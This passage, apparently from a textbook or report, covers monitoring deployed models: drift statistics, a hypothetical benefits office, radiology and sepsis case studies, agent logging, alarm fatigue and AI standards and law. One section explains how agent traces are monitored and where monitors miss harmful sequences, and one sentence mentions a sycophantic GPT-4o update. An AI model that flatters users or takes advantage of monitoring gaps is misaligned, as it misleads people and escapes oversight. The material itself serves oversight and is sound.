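If 30% of last year's applications had at most 50 words and 45% of this month's do, $D$ is at least 0.15. With 300 applications in each set, a difference above about 0.11 is statistically significant at the 5% level. With 30,000 in each, the threshold falls to about 0.011, so a busy service can get alarms about changes too small to matter. The PSI, by contrast, can be misleading when there are few applications. With ten categories and only 40 new applications, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.2.

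Both measures usually look at one column at a time. Imagine that half of all applicants have children and half have no heating, and that the two are unrelated. Later the same halves remain, but every family with children lacks heating and nobody else does. Neither column has changed. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect the difference because it compares whole records, using a function $k$ that measures how similar two records are:

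$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are random old records, and $y$ and $y'$ are random new ones. If $k$ is 1 for identical records and 0 otherwise, the three averages are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, which gives 0.25. Without a change, the expected result is zero. For free text, a program first has to turn each application into a list of numbers. The result depends on the choice of $k$ and doesn't show which columns changed.

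### A monitor beside the prediction service

These calculations can take longer than a prediction, so it makes sense to run them separately. The service scores an application, returns the result to the caseworker and puts a copy of the record in a queue. Other programs read the queue, compute the drift measures and raise alarms. Nirujan and colleagues found several systems with this design. One of them, by Reda and colleagues, identifies attacks on networks. Its monitor detected drift within 18 seconds while the service handled 2,300 requests a second with a delay of about 50 milliseconds. An office with 300 applications a day could run its checks overnight.

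Each copy should contain the inputs exactly as the model received them, the score, the flag, the time and the model version. It also needs the application number so that the office can add the correct label once it is known. If the office stored only the original form, it couldn't see that the program calculating household income had begun to give different values.

The monitor also needs suitable past data to compare against. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* recommends baselines that include peak periods and seasonal variation. Cobb and Van Looveren's *Context-Aware Drift Detection* explains that standard tests treat recent data as a random sample from the past, but a batch from one Monday in January won't look like a whole year. The paper's method tests for changes after allowing for context that may legitimately vary. The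 office could start by comparing January with earlier Januaries.

Some organisations retrain their models on a schedule instead of looking for drift, but accuracy can still fall. *Matchmaker*, by Mallick, Hsieh and colleagues, reports accuracy drops of up to 40% in two models at a large cloud provider despite frequent retraining.

### Choosing the alarms before release

A team can find out before release which drift measures give useful warnings for its own model. *Augur* (Lewis, Echeverría and colleagues, 2022) proposes a process in which developers introduce artificial drift into their data, in the inputs or in how common each label is, and observe the model's performance and several drift measures. They then choose the measures and thresholds to use after release.

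The benefits office could resample its labelled test set so that the third language gradually replaces the first. Recall would fall to 0.95 when the third language made up 32% of applications, at an index of about 0.34. For this shift, 0.34 would therefore be a more meaningful alarm threshold than 0.25. A shift towards another weak group would need its own threshold.

The results in *Augur*, by Nirujan and colleagues, suggest that different measures suit different purposes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which the PSI sums in both directions, can give an early sign of change. Energy distance, which is based on the distances between records, gives evidence that builds up more steadily as degradation continues. *Augur* presents its experiments as an initial demonstration, so they don't establish how the measures would rank for other models.

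*Using Drift Planning to Improve Safety of Visual Navigation* applies the same idea to a drone that finds its position from camera images. A tool called Portend distorts test data and sets an alarm for conditions in which confidence in the model would fall below what the system needs. In both cases the developers can simulate only the drift they have thought of, and few offices would have tested for a new law on power cuts.

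### Tracing a shift to its source

An alarm may come from a broken form, a new version of the model or a factory closure, and each needs a different response. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, suggest mapping what influences what, inside the system and in the world around it. The team then checks which subsystem the shift came from, then which component inside it could be responsible and, if none could, whether an outside change explains it.

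When a variable on the map shifts, either its direct causes have shifted, which means the change started further up the map, or its relation to those causes has changed. Often both happen at once, and Leest and colleagues show how Shapley values can divide the shift between them. The method replaces old parts of the map with new ones, in every order, and averages the effect of each replacement.

Say the share of applications flagged rises from 18% to 25%, which breaks the 20% limit:

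| | At release | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applications sent by phone | 20% | 60% |
| Flagged, among those sent by phone | 26% | 31% |
| Flagged, among the others | 16% | 16% |

Changing only the share of applications sent by phone raises the total from 18% to 22%, or from 19% to 25% if the flag rates have already changed. The average effect is 5 points, and the higher flag rate for phone applications accounts for the other 2. Most of the rise therefore comes from people changing how they apply, which the office can't undo. The office should check whether the phone form has stopped sending one of its fields, which might explain the remaining 2 points.

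Leest and colleagues present a vision and a research agenda but no experiment. The attribution depends on the map, so a team that left the phone form off its map would look for the fault elsewhere. Leest and colleagues accept that some shifts will remain unexplained because the cause lies outside the map. Even so, the three questions take little effort and could stop a team from retraining a model to fit the output of a broken form.

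### Late, missing and altered outcomes

The office most wants to monitor recall, but this is the hardest figure to get. Caseworkers read every flagged application promptly, so the office soon knows how many flags were false alarms. It may take weeks before anybody reads the unflagged applications and finds the missed cases.

The office could have a caseworker read 20 randomly chosen unflagged applications each day. With 30 urgent cases among 300 applications and 95% recall, the model misses one or two urgent cases a day among about 246 unflagged applications. After 20 working days, the caseworker will have read 400 unflagged applications and found about two missed cases. If recall had dropped to 85%, she would have found about seven. The office could therefore notice a serious failure within a month, but not a fall from 95% to 93%.

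*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (2026) proposes signals to use in the meantime: how stable the inputs and outputs are, how far predictions have moved from those at launch, and how uncertain the model is, which helps decide which cases people review first. Reviewing uncertain cases first will usually find more mistakes per hour, but it won't reveal an urgent application that the model confidently rejected, so part of the sample has to stay random.

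Some programs are designed to detect failing performance without labels. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents one, D3M, which is meant to ignore harmless shifts and raise an alarm only when the model deteriorates. Its statistical guarantees hold under certain assumptions, and its detection rate varied noticeably between runs. No method of this kind could have detected the change in the law, since neither the applications nor the flags changed.

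A successful model can also change the outcomes that people use to judge it. Suppose the office checks the model's flags against evictions. The model flags a family with an eviction notice, a caseworker pays the arrears, and the family keeps its home. In the records this looks like a false alarm, so the model appears less accurate when staff prevent more evictions. A model retrained on such records would also learn that eviction notices are harmless.

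The office can avoid much of this by having caseworkers judge the need described in the application, regardless of what happened afterwards, and by recording what help people received. The caseworkers shouldn't see the model's flag, because it may influence their judgement. In principle the office could also withhold some flags at random to see what happens without them, but that would make some people in urgent need wait.

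### Assess-AI and labels from radiology reports

Hospitals that use AI to detect bleeding in the brain have a source of labels that the benefits office lacks, because a radiologist writes a report on every scan. The American College of Radiology (ACR) uses these reports in Assess-AI, a registry that monitors AI products in clinical use. Hospitals send it the product's results, the reports with patients' identities removed, and details such as the type of scanner. A language model uses each report to label the scan, for example by whether the radiologist found a haemorrhage. The registry compares that label with the product's result and shows each hospital how often the two agree, over time and relative to other hospitals. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* calls these labels "surrogate ground truth", because no radiologist has checked them.

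The registry covers 12 uses, including blood clots in the lung and fractures of the neck, according to ACR (2026). When a product and a report disagree, hospital staff can open the scan, the report and the product's result together to see which was wrong. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) gives the example of a scanner upgrade that lowers agreement. Filtering the results by scanner and software version would show the connection. Such checks are particularly useful because most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring, according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026).

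A separate study shows how much monitoring depends on the labels. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used nine language models to label reports on 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals. A commercial haemorrhage detector had already analysed every scan. Two radiologists reviewed 1,726 of the reports, mostly ones where the detector and the language models disagreed, and found 236 too vague or incomplete to classify. On the rest, the best language model correctly identified 85% of the reports of haemorrhage and 72% of those without one. These were difficult cases, so the models would probably do better on ordinary reports. Some mistakes occurred because the prompt specified bleeding inside the skull but didn't explicitly exclude bruises on the scalp.

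The detector's measured performance also changed with the labeller. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, it scored 0.52 against labels from GPT-4o alone and 0.57 against the majority vote of all nine models, although the scans and the detector's results were identical. A hospital that replaced its labelling model could easily mistake this difference for a change in the detector, so it should relabel some old reports with the new model before comparing results between months.

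The radiologists in the study had seen the detector's results before they wrote their reports. If a result led a radiologist to report a haemorrhage that wasn't there, the monitor would count the mistake as agreement. It could also count a haemorrhage that both the detector and the radiologist missed as agreement. Flanders and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and reading the reports more accurately cannot remove it.

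### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from Epic, a supplier of medical record software, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, of which about 7% involved sepsis. The model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, meaning that it gave a random case with sepsis a higher score than a random case without it 63% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and Epic's documentation had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

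At the alert threshold studied, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, the group a warning could help most.

Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Tuning the threshold would change the number of alerts but not the AUC. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients first.

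In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) also found that the original model's AUC fell to roughly chance when they excluded scores from after clinicians had recognised the illness. An order for tests or antibiotics enters the record and may raise the score, so the model can appear to predict sepsis that the doctor has already recognised. Anyone monitoring such a model should use only the scores available before staff acted.

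The model may have performed poorly at that hospital from its first day, without any drift. Comparing its performance with the supplier's figures could have revealed this within months, but a monitor that only checked for changes since launch would have shown the model as stable.

### Language models and agents

A language model often has no clear reference distribution, because its users rarely know what it was trained on and people ask it things nobody planned for. The office can still compare this month's traffic with last month's, but it will learn most from reading records of what the model did.

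If the office uses an agent that reads an application, looks up earlier claims and drafts a reply, a log of the final reply isn't enough. One identifier should link every step of the same task:

| Log entry | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Prompt, standing instructions and model version | Did a change of wording or an update come before the fault? |
| Documents and search results | Did a false statement come from a file or from the model? |
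| Each tool call, with its inputs and result | Did the agent open the wrong record, or carry on after an error? |
| Draft reply and the caseworker's edits | What did staff correct? |
| Later outcome | Did help arrive in time? |

Such a log contains intimate details about people in difficulty, so the office needs to limit who can read it and how long it keeps the entries.

A grader can then check a random sample of the tasks, which gives a failure rate after correction for the grader's own errors. Random sampling finds rare failures slowly, though. If one task in 1,000 goes badly wrong and the office grades 15 a day, it will see such a case about once in 67 working days. So the office should also examine every task that ended in a complaint, a tool error or a refused permission, but leave these extra checks out of the failure rate.

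Reports from users can reveal faults that no one wrote a test for, but their number is a poor measure of quality. Caseworkers report a letter addressed to the wrong person but overlook a plausible sentence about a benefit that doesn't exist, and a drop in reports may mean that staff have stopped checking.

Agents are harder to monitor because a series of individually acceptable actions can cause harm. An agent may open one family's file, open a neighbour's to compare addresses, and send a letter, all with permission, yet the letter might contain the neighbour's income. A program can apply a fixed rule before the last step, such as blocking any letter written after the agent has opened files from two households. The rule will also block some harmless letters, which a caseworker can release.

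Rules can't cover every harmful sequence, so developers also use language models to read records of agents' work. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a method in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, so that reviewers can notice patterns across many of them. For example, a click farm may consist of thousands of page visits that each look innocent. Summaries make large volumes readable, but later stages lose any detail the first summary omits. Detectors that read the full record, like those in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, also miss real cases, so an absence of alarms is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

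If the agent takes an action that nobody can reverse, such as making a payment or sending a message to an applicant, finding the problem in the log afterwards is too late. The office should require staff to approve such actions beforehand and use the log to check whether they read what they approve.

### Alarm fatigue

People who see many false alarms start to ignore the real ones. This can happen with both the model's flags and alarms about the model.

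The share of a model's flags that are wrong depends partly on how common urgent cases are. If a model catches 95% of urgent applications and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary ones, about half of its flags are correct when 10% of applications are urgent. In a quiet month when 5% are urgent, only about a third are correct, although the model's error rates have not changed. Coombs and colleagues describe the same effect in hospitals where a condition is rarer than in the data used to approve a product. They suggest resetting staff's expectations or considering another product.

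An office that tests 40 inputs for drift every day at the 5% level will get an average of two false alarms a day even if nothing has changed. *McUDI* (2024) studied drift alarms for models that predict equipment failures. On data about disks, an alarm based on the KS statistic caught 72% of the drifts but correctly recognised only 9% of the periods without drift. A program that raised the alarm every time would have had a better average of the two rates. McUDI's own method, which takes the model into account, caught 69% of the drifts and recognised 44% of the periods without drift. On a second data set it recognised only 1% of those periods, so it doesn't work reliably on all data.

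The office can reduce the load by linking each alarm to a decision. A small shift in the length of applications can go into a weekly report. If the index exceeds the threshold from the simulated drift, someone should label a fresh sample, and a failed recall check should be reported to the manager who can withdraw the model. ACR's guidance for imaging departments likewise calls for "stop rules" set in advance. If an alarm has gone off 20 times and nobody has ever acted on it, the office should change its threshold or remove the alarm.

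### From an incident to a new test

Suppose that, after nine days, a caseworker opens an application the model did not flag and finds a family without electricity. The office first has to help the family and check recent applications for similar cases. If many are waiting, it may return to an earlier version of the model or have staff read every application for a while. Before retraining the model, the office should save the application, the score and the full configuration, because the fault may be hard to reproduce later.

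The repair depends on whether the specification already counted power cuts as urgent. If it didn't, the office has to change the requirement first. Caseworkers would then relabel the affected part of the test set, and the office would calculate recall again under the new definition.

The family's application becomes a test that every later version must pass. Developers could easily pass a single test with a narrow fix, such as a rule that looks for the word "electricity", so the office should write variants in each language that mention a dead meter, a fridge of spoiled food or a medical device without power, and withhold some from the developers. It also needs ordinary applications that mention electricity, such as a question about a bill already paid, to check that the fix doesn't flag those too.

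The monitoring also needs fixing, because nine days passed before an attentive caseworker discovered the problem. A daily sample of unflagged applications might have revealed it sooner, but only if the readers were applying the new law. The office should give them the revised definition on the day it takes effect and start a new series of recall figures from that date, because figures based on the old definition can no longer show whether the model is getting worse.

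## How standards, laws and company roles connect the checks

When a model fails a recall check, somebody has to read the result, understand what it means for applicants and have the authority to act, for example by taking the model out of service. Standards and laws on AI mostly concern this part of the work. They set out which decisions an organisation has to make and record, and who is accountable for them, but the organisation chooses nearly all the numbers itself.

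### From a test result to a decision

Suppose the benefits office tests a new version of its flagging model on 320 urgent applications and the model misses eight. The release gate allows nine misses overall. But six of the eight are among the 50 applications in the smallest language group, so recall for that group is 88%, below the 90% the office requires.

A model that truly catches 90% of cases would miss six or more out of 50 almost four times in ten, so the developers may reasonably object that this result is bad luck. But the result would be even more likely from a model that catches 85%. A manager who has promised a release date might accept the objection anyway, so the office should decide in advance who rules on it.

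The remedies also involve more than the model. For example, staff could read every application in that language themselves. If 30 such applications arrive each day and the model flags 18% of the other 270, staff would have about 79 applications a day to read right away, but they can manage only 60. Someone would have to pay for more staff or let other applicants wait, and neither a tester nor a developer can make that choice.

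One possible division of the decisions looks like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose | Head of the benefits service, after hearing applicants, charities and caseworkers | Answers for the whole service |
| Set the thresholds | The same head, with the intake manager | They know the harm of a missed case and how many applications staff can read |
| Run the tests | A tester outside the development team | Gains nothing from a pass |
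| Accept the remaining risk | The director | Controls the money that could reduce it |
| Respond to alarms | The intake manager on duty | Can check the affected applications the same day |
| Stop the model | The intake manager on duty | Can't wait for a meeting |
| Restart the model | The director, after new tests | Has to accept the risk again |

Stopping a faulty model can cause staff to miss more urgent applications than keeping it would. If staff read 60 of the day's 300 applications in order of arrival, they would see about six of the 30 urgent ones. A model that catches only 70% would still flag 21. The intake manager therefore needs a fallback as well as a way to turn the model off. She might keep the flags in the languages where the model works and have staff read the applications in other languages.

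The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI divides responsibility in a similar way. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital policy department, lists four responsibilities for systemic risk that developers must allocate: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At the benefits office, the head of service could own the risk, a risk officer could support her and monitor it, an internal auditor could provide assurance and a board could oversee them all. The code also requires developers to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. It doesn't apply to the benefits office, but the same requirement would be useful there, because a tester can't check four languages with a budget for labels in only one.

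### The NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) groups these decisions under four functions. Govern applies across the organisation, while the other three can apply to a particular system at particular stages.

| Function | What it involves | Evidence the office could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Setting policies, roles and accountability | The division of decisions, signed by the director |
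| Map | Establishing the purpose, the setting and who might be affected | The definition of "urgent" and the list of excluded uses |
| Measure | Choosing measures, testing and tracking risks | Recall in each language, with the number of cases |
| Manage | Deciding whether to proceed, and responding when something goes wrong | The release decision, the risks accepted and the rule for stopping the model |

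NIST's framework is voluntary, so nobody has to produce this evidence, and NIST doesn't certify organisations that follow it. The framework also sets no limit on acceptable risk, so an office could map its purpose properly, measure a recall of 80% and decide that this is good enough. But the decision would be on record, where applicants and charities could challenge it.

Organisations also have to resolve conflicts between the framework's aims, although the framework can help them notice these conflicts. For example, NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI include protecting privacy and managing harmful bias, and these two aims conflicted when the benefits office considered merging the smaller languages in its archive.

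NIST is revising version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 ordered it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. An office could still compare a model's results across languages after such a change, but an organisation that uses the framework as its only checklist might get less encouragement to do so. NIST is also adding guidance for particular fields. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

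### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

An organisation that wants outside confirmation of its procedures can use ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to direct its work and correct mistakes. The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, according to ISO/IEC (2026). That publication is the European edition, which has no technical differences from the 2023 original, according to BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026).

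To claim conformity with the standard, the office would need a documented AI policy, assigned roles, an assessment of its risks and a plan for dealing with them. It would also have to assess how the system could affect people, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data, testing and event logs. The office has to state which controls it uses and justify leaving out the others. The standard doesn't set which measures the office uses to judge its model, or what results are good enough.

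That freedom limits what a certificate can prove, and the certificate covers only the management system, not the model. If the office sets its recall threshold at 70%, measures 72% and has the director sign the release, a certification auditor could find every step in order even though the model misses 28 of every 100 urgent applications. The auditor might ask how 70% fits with the office's policy of helping people in time, but the standard sets no minimum recall.

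ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, and is meant to support their competence, consistency and reliability (ISO/IEC, 2025). A more competent auditor is more likely to notice that nobody has tested the smallest language, but still certifies the management system rather than the model. An office that buys a model from a certified supplier should therefore also ask for test results on applications like its own.

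### The Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue

A standard can require a team to protect personal data without explaining how. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) collects reusable solutions from 205 academic works and 69 items from industry, government and other practitioners. Each entry describes a problem and its solution, with benefits, drawbacks and known uses. The catalogue groups the solutions into governance patterns for industries, organisations and teams, process patterns for the steps of development, and product patterns for the design of the system.

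A regulatory sandbox is a governance pattern in which the regulator relaxes some requirements for a small, temporary trial of a new product and adds safeguards. Nobody can know how the product will work in the real world before someone tries it there, but the usual rules may delay the trial. The drawbacks, according to Lu and colleagues, are that applying may cost extra and that the product may not work well on a larger scale or in another context. For example, the benefits office would learn little about the other three languages from a trial in a town where nearly everyone applies in one.

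A principle such as fairness can remain only a statement in a policy document because developers can't tell when the system satisfies it. Acceptance testing is a process pattern in which the team writes the principle as a concrete requirement and agrees with the customer on a test for it, as the office did with its 90% floor for each language. However, people may start to treat the test as the whole principle, when the model could pass in every language and still miss people who write very short applications.

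For privacy, the catalogue includes a product pattern called the federated learner. Several benefits offices might want a joint model but have good reason not to pool their applicants' files. With federated learning, each office trains a copy on its own computers and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a coordinator, which combines them. But nobody can inspect the combined data, so one office's labelling mistakes are harder to find. The parameter changes can also reveal something about the people in the files.

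Some patterns depend on others. Lu and colleagues connect a governance pattern, in which an organisation can require a software bill of materials (a list of a system's components), with a product pattern, a registry that holds these lists. If the benefits office required the list but never built the registry, staff would have to update the list by hand and would probably forget a component eventually.

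The catalogue is a good source of ideas, but it gives weak evidence that any of them work. A known use shows that somebody adopted a pattern, not that the pattern prevented harm. Its literature search also ended in July 2022, before most organisations had any experience with language-model agents.

### Internal and outside audits

An auditor checks whether people made these decisions properly and whether the evidence supports them. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method for auditors who work inside the company building the system. The method, SMACTR, is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

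| Stage | Question for the benefits office | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | What is the model for, and whom could it harm? | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Who takes part, and what do they know about its weaknesses? | Map of stakeholders; record of interviews and fieldwork |
| Artifact collection | Do the records exist, and do they agree? | Audit checklist; datasheets; model cards |
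| Testing | How does the model behave in difficult cases? | Results of adversarial tests; chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | What has to change before release? | Analysis of possible failures; plan for reducing risks; design history; summary report |

The analysis of failures comes from older branches of engineering. The auditor lists ways the system could fail and judges how likely and how serious each one is. For the office, one entry might be "caseworkers open the list late on Fridays", which no test of the model would reveal. The design history contains the documents behind each decision, so a later reader can see whether the team knew about a problem when it released the model.

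Internal auditors can read the code, question the developers and raise objections before anyone uses the model. Their main weakness is that they share their employer's interests, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge. If the director has already announced the model to the press, an auditor who recommends against releasing it may worry about her job. The director could also limit the audit to accuracy, leaving out whether the office should use a model at all. Raji and colleagues illustrate SMACTR with a hypothetical company, so their paper can't show how often such an audit would stop a bad release.

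The office can reduce the pressure by having the auditor report to its board instead of the director, and by requiring the director to answer each finding in writing. It can't remove the pressure entirely while it pays the auditor's salary.

Outside auditors find it easier to publish unwelcome results, but they often have less access. Moshood and colleagues could test only about half of the safety claims in two system cards by prompting the models. But auditors sometimes need other data more than they need access to a model's inner workings. The researchers at Michigan Medicine exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis model by comparing its scores with patients' records. An outside auditor of the benefits office could learn a lot from a random sample of unflagged applications without seeing the code.

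An outside auditor isn't necessarily independent, because a company that chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to publish the report can look for a lenient one. These arrangements matter for current US efforts, including Illinois SB 315, which addresses independent audits. The Associated Press reports that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so ignoring the auditor would break a signatory's promise but would not in itself be illegal.

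### Intended purpose and the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, which is binding, much depends on a system's intended purpose. *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, repeats the Act's definition of intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, the technical documentation and any promotional or sales material. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Performance is the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose.

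Including sales material in the definition of a model's intended purpose stops a provider from promising one thing to customers and another to inspectors. If a provider promised in a brochure that its model "finds every family in crisis", it would have trouble arguing that it had only intended the model to find 95% of them.

The intended purpose also decides whether the Act's strictest duties for permitted systems apply. The Act lists high-risk uses, including judging whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system whose purpose doesn't match a listed use isn't high-risk on that ground. The office's model only affects the order in which staff read applications, so the office has a reasonable argument that the model falls outside the list.

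The argument could fail because the list also covers systems that prioritise emergency calls, which a regulator might consider similar. The office can't rely on caseworkers making the final decisions, because under the draft guidelines human involvement doesn't remove high-risk status. Under the same guidelines, connected AI systems count as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. If another program used the flags to recommend who should receive money, the office would have to assess the two together.

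A provider of a high-risk system has the following duties, among others:

| Duty | What the provider has to do | What it still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find and reduce risks throughout the lifecycle, and test against measures and thresholds set beforehand | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Logging | Build the system so that it records relevant events automatically | Which details make an event traceable |
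| Accuracy | Reach an appropriate level for the purpose and declare it in the instructions | The level |
| Quality management | Document procedures and responsibilities for design, testing, data and changes | How to organise the work |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse evidence on performance after release, and report serious incidents | Which signals to collect and how many cases to sample |

The benefits office already has much of this evidence. But the Act lets providers assess their own conformity for most of the listed uses, including public benefits, so an outside body might not examine the evidence before release. Self-assessment has the same conflict of interest as an internal audit.

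These duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the amended Act covers high-risk systems already in service by those dates only if their design later changes significantly, but it isn't clear whether public authorities get the same delay. An office that retrains its model every few months would need to know whether retraining counts as such a change.

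### The European standards

Harmonised standards are meant to help providers work out what the Act requires when it uses general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If a provider follows a standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, regulators presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

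CEN-CENELEC has finished one of the harmonised standards, EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect as a harmonised standard to 14 October. As of October 2026, the others were still in development. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is a draft that went out for comment in May, and its *prEN 18229-1*, a draft on logging, is due for publication on 30 May 2027. If that date holds, providers will have about six months to apply the logging standard before the first high-risk duties begin.

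The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, which may differ from the final text, requires test plans to contain numerical limits or other verifiable measures for accepting results. A provider can hand work to contractors but remains responsible for it, and a specific role must be responsible for approving the measures that control risks. The draft also requires each version of a system to be linked to its evidence, which would prevent the office from presenting the March model's test results as the June model's.

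Requirements also mustn't conflict with one another. The office's limits conflict in weeks when more than about 21% of applications are urgent, so the office would have to include its rule for those weeks in the requirements. Checking the document this way improves on a list of three percentages before anyone has trained a model.

In the draft, however, "quality" covers compliance with regulation but not the customer expectations that ISO 9001, the general quality standard, includes. An office could therefore meet the draft standard with a model that caseworkers find too awkward to use. Several of the draft's clauses adapt ISO/IEC 42001, but a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't bring the Act's presumption of conformity. An office that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can use a mapping between its existing system and its duties under the Act, according to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026).

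### Accountability or paperwork

One reason to make such processes mandatory is that results are hard to mandate. No legislator could choose a single recall figure to suit benefits applications, brake systems and job interviews. But a law can require organisations to set thresholds before they see the results, name the person who accepts a shortfall and keep records that others can inspect. If OpenAI had been required to test every written requirement or explain why not, it would have been clear before the GPT-4o update that the company had no release test for sycophancy, though the model might still have passed a poor test.

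Mandatory rules are also fairer to people who can't go elsewhere. Someone who needs benefits can't switch to another office the way an unhappy customer can leave a music service. A voluntary framework is least likely to help where managers are short of money or time, because they can skip it.

The objection to process rules is that documents are easier to inspect than performance, so organisations and inspectors may both concentrate on documents. The draft of EN 18286 requires providers to write their quality management system documentation for auditors, and separately requires clear instructions for users. A caseworker who spends four days helping to write procedures that only an auditor will read has four fewer days to look for urgent cases among the unflagged applications. A process rule also can't prevent an organisation from setting itself an easy target and documenting it well.

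EU legislators have accepted part of this criticism. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus, says that late standards and slow preparations in member states made compliance "heavier than expected". The law also simplifies documentation for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This should help those companies, but their models can harm as many people as those of large companies.

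The objection applies most to documents that nobody uses to make a decision, and much less to records that could prove the organisation wrong, such as a threshold dated before the test or a count of urgent cases found in a random sample. An inspector at the benefits office could start with one family whose application waited nine days, then ask who could have noticed, what they knew and whether they had the authority to act. If the files don't contain the answers, adding more documents of the same kind won't help.

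## What studies show about how the tools are used and whether they work

A benefits office could follow all the advice so far and still not know whether it had helped any applicants. A tool helps only if it exists for the stage where something goes wrong, staff use it, they use it correctly, and the results lead them to improve the system. Suppose half of all offices use a fairness toolkit, half of those use it correctly, and half of those fix what they find; then only one office in eight has a better model because of the toolkit. Researchers know much more about which tools exist than about what happens after someone installs them.

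### Which tools exist

Kuehnert and colleagues searched the research literature and found 226 tools that give concrete help with responsible AI. Only 82 (36.3%) came with any evidence that someone had checked their usability or effectiveness. This count is generous because they accepted a hypothetical case study or a test of the code as a check. Model cards are among the 82, but Bhat and colleagues found that published cards fell well short of the original proposal.

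Of the 82 tools, 78.0% address the work of developers and 18.3% address the work of an organisation's leaders. Only eight (9.8%) are for the people a system affects. One of these, Microsoft's Community Jury, gives them a say when an organisation is deciding whether to build the system. Many of the others are for use after release, such as a browser extension that tells people who might be targeting them with political advertisements. An applicant to the benefits office would therefore find few tools to help her challenge the model before it was in use.

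Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, studied a larger collection, the OECD's catalogue, which listed 938 tools in July 2025. The most common aims are transparency, fairness and robustness, while few tools deal with security or environmental impact. Training materials are the least common type. The catalogue includes 24 trust marks, which are labels or certificates for AI systems that meet certain criteria. Papademas and colleagues compared lifecycle stages only for these 24, and their results look quite different from those of Kuehnert and colleagues.

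| Part of the lifecycle | Share of the 82 checked tools (Kuehnert and colleagues) | Coverage by the 24 trust marks (Papademas and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to build | 17.1% (value), 32.9% (problem formulation) | Low |
| Collecting and processing data | 50.0% (collection), 53.7% (processing) | Low |
| Testing and validation | 47.6% (testing), 51.2% (validation) | High |
| Monitoring | 26.8% | High |

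The two counts disagree about data and monitoring mainly because they cover different things. Trust marks concentrate on validation and operation because a certifier needs a finished system to inspect, whereas a software library for cleaning data needs only a data set. The percentages in the middle column also leave out tools that nobody had checked. A developer can try a data-cleaning tool on a public data set in an afternoon, but a fair check of a monitoring tool takes months of live use, so monitoring tools may be less likely to be among the 82.

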